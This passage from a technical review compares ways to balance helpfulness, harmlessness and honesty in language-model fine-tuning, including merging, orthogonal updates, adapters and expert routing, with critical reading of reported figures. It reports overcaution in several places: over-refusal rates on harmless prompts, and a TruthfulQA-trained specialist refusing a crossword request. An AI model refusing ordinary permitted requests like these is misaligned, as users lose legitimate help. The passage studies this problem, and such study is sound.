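No update rule can make one response match two incompatible labels. In the 70/30 example, the two gradients are exactly opposed, so projecting either against the other leaves a zero gradient. A method that gives priority to safety would therefore teach the model always to refuse, and one that gives priority to helpfulness would teach it always to answer. Giving one objective priority is useful when a customer's data are malicious, because the developer knows which label should take precedence. When both objectives are legitimate, a developer who chooses a rule is also choosing between the objectives, and may do so without noticing that they conflict.

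Failures are easier to see when each example has its own limit. If one example requires a refusal probability above 0.9 and another with the same prompt requires one below 0.1, the weights on both examples keep growing. Allowing violations stops this growth, but the model still violates at least one of the limits.

Chen and colleagues' example with weights of 5% and 95% shows the same thing for conflict-averse descent. It has two prompts, and the objectives prefer opposite responses to both. These are the losses after 100 steps:

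| Method | Objective with 5% weight | Objective with 95% weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Conflict-averse descent | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

When labels are completely opposed, the two losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ must satisfy $e^{-L_1}+e^{-L_2}\le 1$, and the sum equals 1 on the Pareto front. The sum was 0.91 before training and between 0.997 and 0.999 after training with each of the three methods. All three therefore ended very close to the front and differed only in where along it they stopped. Ordinary gradient descent ended with the lowest weighted loss.

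## Remedies that give each objective its own parameters

If objectives interfere because they change the same weights, a developer can try giving each objective its own weights. The developer can train a separate model or adapter for each objective and merge them afterwards, or keep them separate and use a router to choose between them for each request. Either way, one objective's gradients no longer change another's parameters, but the models or adapters still have to produce a single response together.

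### Merging specialists

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) made merging popular in alignment with *Rewarded Soups*. They trained one copy of a model with RL for each reward and then averaged the copies' weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes the weights of the copy trained on reward *i*, and the multipliers $w_i$ sum to one. With two rewards, the developer trains two models and can then produce any blend of them without further training. Training on weighted sums of the rewards would take a new run for each weighting. A related method computes each specialist's task vector, which is the difference between its weights after and before fine-tuning, and adds multiples of these vectors to the starting model's weights. These multipliers need not sum to one.

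The two-weight model of refusals shows what a merged model can lack. Suppose one specialist trains only on refusing harmful prompts, which have the features (1, 1), so its two weights always rise together, say to (2, 2). Another trains only on answering harmless lookalikes, which have the features (1, 0), so only its first weight changes, say to −4.

| Model | Weights | Refuses harmful prompt | Refuses lookalike |
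|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness specialist | (2, 2) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Helpfulness specialist | (−4, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average of the two | (−1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Sum of the task vectors | (−2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| One model trained on both | (−4, 8) | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Neither specialist was trained on both kinds of prompt, so neither learned to tell them apart, and merging the two can't add much of an ability they both lack. Multiplying the first task vector by 4 and the second by 3 would give (−4, 8), but a developer could find those multipliers only by testing on both kinds of prompt. Tanwar and Atanasova's specialist reward models had the same weakness.

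### Merging compared with mixing data

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using DPO. They trained chat versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on ten preference datasets, sorted into five groups by what the ratings measured. The table shows the effect of training on one objective at a time. Helpfulness is the average score on eight tests, mostly of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and honesty is the share of answers without invented facts.

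| Model and training data | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe responses | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before DPO | 58.8 | 53.5% | 91.2% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3, helpfulness | 59.6 | 55.0% | 89.8% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3, honesty | 59.0 | 54.7% | 92.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3, harmlessness | 58.8 | 53.3% | 92.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral, before DPO | 41.7 | 62.2% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Mistral, helpfulness | 42.5 | 60.6% | 74.8% | 80.7% |
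| Mistral, honesty | 40.6 | 65.2% | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Mistral, harmlessness | 41.9 | 59.0% | 85.4% | 69.5% |

The researchers conclude that helpfulness training benefits all three objectives, while honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other. Their harmlessness score is the average of the last two columns, which hides opposite changes in the two. Helpfulness training raised this average because the models refused fewer harmless prompts, but both models became less safe, and Mistral became less honest. Honesty training did the reverse, making both models safer but more prone to over-refusal.

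The evidence that harmlessness training damages honesty is weak. On a 500-question test, the drop is about 16 answers for Mistral and one for Llama.

Yang and colleagues then merged the five models trained on the different groups of data and compared the results with models trained on mixed data. Each score below is the average of the percentage changes in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from the starting model.

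| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixed in fixed proportions | +3.9% | +0.2% |
| Data filtered to reduce conflict | +10.2% | +1.5% |
| Equal average of weights | +7.4% | 0.0% |
| Rewarded soup | +9.6% | −0.2% |
| TSVM | +13.0% | +2.5% |
| RESM | +15.0% | +3.4% |

TSVM splits each model's weight changes into separate directions, keeps the strongest, and makes the directions from different models perpendicular before adding them. RESM, proposed in the study that compared these methods, also adjusts how much each model contributes and how many directions to keep in each layer. Both beat the best data mixture, but simple averaging did not.

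On Llama, RESM leads the filtered mixture mostly because it balances the objectives differently. It answered 69.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 50.1% for the filtered mixture, but was slightly less safe and less helpful. The Mistral results are more persuasive, because RESM did better there on helpfulness, safety and over-refusal and lost only half a point on honesty. The comparison still favours merging somewhat, since the researchers tried 13 merging methods but only three kinds of mixture, and judged them all on the same tests.

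Merging also reduced honesty less than training in stages did. When the researchers trained Llama with DPO on three groups of data in succession, its honesty score fell from 56.0% after the first stage to 53.2% after the third, while the model merged with RESM scored 54.5%. For Mistral, the score fell from 61.3% to 57.4% with staged training, and the merged model scored 59.2%.

### Preference vectors and orthogonal updates

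*Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) constructs the task vector for each objective from two trained copies of the model. One copy trains with DPO on the preference pairs, and the other trains on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The difference between their weights is the preference vector. The subtraction removes changes that both copies share, such as those caused by the style of the training text.

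The vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness have a positive cosine similarity, which suggests that the objectives conflict only mildly overall. But a single similarity for the whole model can hide a conflict on particular prompts. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet they have opposite signs for the second weight. If that weight matters mainly for risky requests, the objectives conflict on those requests.

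*OrthAlign* (2025) separates the objectives during training instead of afterwards. After the model trains on one objective, the method finds the main directions in which the weights changed. It then restricts training on the next objective to directions perpendicular to these and limits the size of the changes. Gradient projection, by contrast, compares the two objectives' gradients at each step.

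In the two-weight model, this idea works perfectly. Safety training moves the weights from (0, 0) to (2, 2), so the second stage may move them only along the perpendicular direction (−1, 1). This adds as much to one weight as it takes from the other, so the harmful prompt's refusal logit stays at 4. Training on the lookalike alone can then bring the weights to (−4, 8), the same result as training one model on both prompts.

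The protection covers only prompts like those in the safety data. Suppose another harmful prompt shows weaker signs of bad intent, with features (1, 0.5). The model refuses it with probability 0.95 after safety training but only 0.50 after the second stage. In a real network, later layers also combine the outputs of earlier ones, so perpendicular changes in one layer can still affect the same behaviour. O-LoRA, a similar method, did poorly in Azarbal and colleagues' experiments.

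### Safety training in an adapter

A low-rank adapter separates safety from other abilities more simply, because the original weights stay frozen. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested this on reasoning models. After SFT on refusals, the models were about as safe as fully fine-tuned models but kept their ability in mathematics, science and programming. The large losses in *Safety Tax*, which came from training all the weights, are therefore avoidable.

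Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute this to less interference between the safety update and the weights used for reasoning. An adapter also has far fewer trainable parameters. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536, while the full layer has about 16.8 million. The adapter may therefore preserve reasoning because it changes the model less overall. Comparing it with full fine-tuning that uses a lower learning rate and reaches the same level of safety would help separate these explanations.

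An adapter can also preserve reasoning by failing to learn, as happened when Xie and colleagues trained one on the original short refusals.

### Routing among experts

Instead of merging specialists, a developer can keep them as experts within one model. In Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2024), in *H3Fusion*, this starts with three copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, trained by SFT for helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. The combined model has one set of attention layers but keeps all three versions of each feed-forward layer. For an internal activation *h*, the layer's output is

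$$\sum_i G_i(h)\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(h)$$

where $\mathrm{FFN}_i$ is expert *i* and $G_i(h)$ is the weight the router gives it. In the main version, the router uses the two highest-scoring experts in each layer and ignores the third. The researchers then train the router and the experts on all three datasets together.

An additional gating loss trains the router to select the expert that matches the dataset a prompt came from. A regularisation term limits the size of each expert's weights. The table compares the resulting models with the specialists and with models trained by ordinary SFT on the combined data. The honesty score is the product of the truthful and informative rates.

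| Model | Win rate | Unsafe answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before fine-tuning | 13.8% | 42.0% | 18.8% |
| Helpfulness specialist | 66.5% | 46.0% | 26.9% |
| Harmlessness specialist | 59.9% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Honesty specialist | 6.8% | 3.2% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary SFT on all three datasets | 72.0% | 31.6% | 42.8% |
| Experts | 72.0% | 30.4% | 39.9% |
| Experts with gating loss | 70.0% | 27.6% | 43.3% |
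| Experts with gating loss and regularisation | 74.0% | 29.0% | 42.1% |
| Experts with the best settings found | 80.0% | 28.8% | 41.7% |

The honesty specialist's training data explains why it became less helpful than the untrained model, a drop that looks like interference between objectives. It trained on only 1,425 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, where non-answers count as truthful, and its sample responses include such non-answers. When a user asked for help with a crossword, the model apologised and said it couldn't help, and when another wanted nicer handwriting, it replied that it had no comment.

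Honesty did not require this loss of helpfulness. A model trained with ordinary SFT on the combined data scored slightly higher on honesty than the honesty specialist and won 72.0% of comparisons. It also did better than the helpfulness specialist on helpfulness and slightly better than the harmlessness specialist on safety. Compared with the specialists, the model showed no measurable interference from mixing the datasets, so there was little for the experts to fix.

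With the same training settings, the experts and ordinary SFT were about equally good. The best version of the experts won 80.0% of comparisons, but Tekin and colleagues found it by searching over settings and don't report a similar search for ordinary SFT. The experts also had the advantages of 15.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the ordinary model, and of having already been trained as specialists on the same data. They take 3.6 seconds to answer, compared with 1.5 for the original model, because the researchers ran them one after another.

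Small differences in the table are probably noise. With 805 test prompts, a win rate of 72% has a margin of error of about 3 points. The experts' win rates are all whole numbers, which suggests a smaller test, and with 100 prompts the margin would be about 9 points.

These datasets are also easy to tell apart, because they consist of everyday instructions, harmful questions and questions about misconceptions. None of the three tests measures over-refusal, so the results can't show whether ordinary SFT on the combined data made the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The version of *H3Fusion* published in 2026 (Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues) also reports a 6.18% advantage over merging methods.

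### TrinityX and AlignX

Two later systems use the same datasets and try to improve the routing. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces TrinityX, which gives each objective its own low-rank adapter. A router weights each adapter based on the prompt and a fixed importance score. Extra loss terms control how widely the router spreads weight across the adapters and discourage abrupt changes in its weighting.

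Kashyap and colleagues followed this with AlignX. They state that SFT causes interference between conflicting objectives, and they call the wider failure "Axis Collapse". It has two parts: training on one objective makes the model forget another, and routers choose the wrong experts. AlignX tries to prevent both in two stages:

1. It fine-tunes a model for each objective, with an instruction in the prompt that describes the desired behaviour. It then combines the model's task vector and average activations into a short list of 256 numbers.
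2. A router ranks the experts for each prompt. Two further scores, one based on a fractal dimension and the other on how tightly an expert's activations cluster, determine how much each expert contributes to the output.

The fractal dimension is $\log N/\log(1/\epsilon)$, where *N* is the number of clusters and ε is their resolution, which AlignX sets to 0.05. If the three experts had 10, 15 and 20 clusters and otherwise equal scores, AlignX would give them 31%, 34% and 36% of the weight, which is close to averaging them. Neither score measures whether an expert is right for the prompt. Tight clusters show that an expert's activations are consistent, which they can be even when the expert is wrong.

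The direct evidence for Axis Collapse is a plot of model activations. Points for the three objectives form clear groups in the helpfulness model and overlap in the honesty model. The paper's explanation is that separate training creates disjoint feature spaces, but this is hard to reconcile with overlapping points. The plot also doesn't show that overlap makes responses worse.

AlignX's headline result is a 171.5% gain in win rate. These are the relevant figures for Llama 2:

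| Comparison | System | Win rate | Unsafe answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Base model" rows | H3Fusion | 13.79% | 42.00% | 18.82% |
| | TrinityX | 36.75% | 41.03% | 40.66% |
| | AlignX | 37.45% | 40.20% | 39.60% |
| Complete systems | H3Fusion | 80.00% | 28.80% | 41.73% |
| | TrinityX | 96.75% | 30.03% | 98.66% |
| | AlignX | 91.15% | 29.35% | 91.10% |

The 171.5% comes from comparing 37.45 with 13.79, which is the win rate of Llama 2 before Tekin and colleagues fine-tuned it, not a result of H3Fusion. In the same rows, AlignX's win rate is less than one point higher than TrinityX's. Among the complete systems, AlignX beats H3Fusion by 11 points but has a lower win rate and honesty score than TrinityX.

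The very high honesty scores also need explaining. Tekin and colleagues took 1,425 training pairs from half of the TruthfulQA questions and kept the other half for testing. The TrinityX and AlignX papers describe the same split but then mention expanding the training data to 5,678 pairs, which is the number in all of TruthfulQA, including the test questions. If the description is accurate, the models may have trained on answers to their test questions.

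Other details make it hard to tell what the experiments tested. TrinityX's experts are meant to replace layers in Llama 2 that take 4,096 numbers as input, but its list of settings describes experts that take 500 word-frequency scores. AlignX supposedly uses over 35% less memory and time than earlier expert models, but its table gives no memory figure for H3Fusion and shows AlignX taking slightly longer to answer.

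### The missing comparison

To show that separate parameters prevent interference, researchers would have to compare them with ordinary SFT on the combined data, using the same examples, compute and number of parameters. H3Fusion comes closest to this comparison, and its experts had no clear advantage at matched settings.

The TrinityX paper includes a "traditional fine-tuning" model without calibrated experts, but doesn't specify whether it was trained on all three datasets. This model's average score was 46.8, compared with 48.4 for the version with calibrated experts and task vectors. The average adds the win rate and honesty score, subtracts the rate of unsafe answers and divides the result by three. With both additional losses, the calibrated experts scored higher without task vectors (50.5) than with them (48.8). Kashyap and colleagues reverse this result, describing it as an increase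 in honesty from adding the task vectors.

AlignX's experiments also remove the task vectors and the experts in turn, but the paper doesn't identify any of these versions as SFT on the combined data, so it doesn't test its claim that SFT causes the interference. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* trains on combined data, but it uses DPO and adjusts the proportions or filters the examples.

### Routing errors and prompts with two objectives

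Routing avoids training one model on two objectives, but it requires choosing the right expert for each prompt. Among Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models, the single model trained on both objectives averaged 75%. With equal numbers of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, a router that always chose the right specialist would score about 95%, and one that always chose the wrong specialist would score about 9%. A router would therefore have to choose correctly more than about 77% of the time to do better than the single model.

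The router has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them, which over-refusing models fail to do. If it misclassifies a harmless question about poisons as dangerous, it will send the question to the expert that refuses. The distinction is easier to make in H3Fusion's tests, where each kind of prompt comes from a different dataset.

Some prompts involve more than one objective. Suppose a parent asks whether leftover antibiotics are safe for a feverish child. A good answer warns against giving them, admits what the model can't judge without an examination, and gives useful advice about the fever. H3Fusion's gating loss uses only one label per training prompt. For a prompt labelled as harmlessness, it adds the negative logarithm of the router's weight on the harmlessness expert. If the router divides its weight equally between that expert and the helpfulness expert,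 the loss is 0.69, and it reaches zero only if the harmlessness expert gets all the weight. The loss therefore discourages the router from combining experts, which a question like the parent's needs.

The router didn't follow its labels closely. For TruthfulQA questions, it mostly used the helpfulness and harmlessness experts together, even though an honesty expert was available. Changing the number of active experts made little difference to the scores. Since the experts continued to train on the combined data, they were probably no longer fully specialized, which may be why the system worked about as well as a single model.

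Blending experts can also produce an incoherent answer. When a user asked how to make a walkway slippery, H3Fusion's answer included non-slip tiles along with wax or paint. Tekin and colleagues suggest that poorly chosen settings can cause such contradictions.

### Adapters trained together

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* presents LambdaMix, a method that avoids training the parts in isolation. It uses RL and gives each objective its own adapter, but trains the adapters together. Each layer has the weights

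$$W(\lambda)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_t \lambda_t B_tA_t$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen original, $B_tA_t$ is the adapter for objective *t*, *r* is its rank and α is a scaling constant. The preference weights $\lambda_t$ sum to one. During training, the method tries many settings of these weights. Each setting determines both how much each adapter contributes to the responses and how much each reward counts in the update. Each adapter therefore learns from both rewards, using responses that the adapters produced together. After training, a user can change the balance by changing λ.

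The researchers tested LambdaMix on four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They measured hypervolume, the area of score combinations that at least one of a method's settings matches or beats. LambdaMix had a larger hypervolume than every merging method on all four models, both for helpfulness and harmlessness and for mathematics with formatting rules. A routing method did better on one model, Olmo 3. LambdaMix needed one training run with 32,000 responses, while merging two specialists used 64,000 and the routing method used 96,000.

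Much of LambdaMix's advantage over other methods doesn't depend on giving each objective its own parameters. On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.874. A version that kept the joint training but always used both adapters equally and gave both rewards equal weight reached 0.820. Its two adapters amount to one larger adapter trained on the sum of the rewards, so neither belongs to a particular objective. It still beat the strongest existing method, which scored 0.776 but had half as many adapter parameters.

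Separate roles gave users far more control over the balance. As the preference weights changed, LambdaMix's average helpfulness score varied by 1.93 points, compared with 0.12 for the version with fixed weights.

This control works on average but can fail on a single prompt. When a user asked about manipulative marketing techniques, the model with all the weight on harmlessness declined and offered ethical alternatives, scoring 4.7 for helpfulness and 10.6 for harmlessness. Equal weights gave 5.7 and 5.8, while putting all the weight on helpfulness gave 8.0 and 7.8. Equal weights were therefore worse on both objectives than weighting helpfulness alone.
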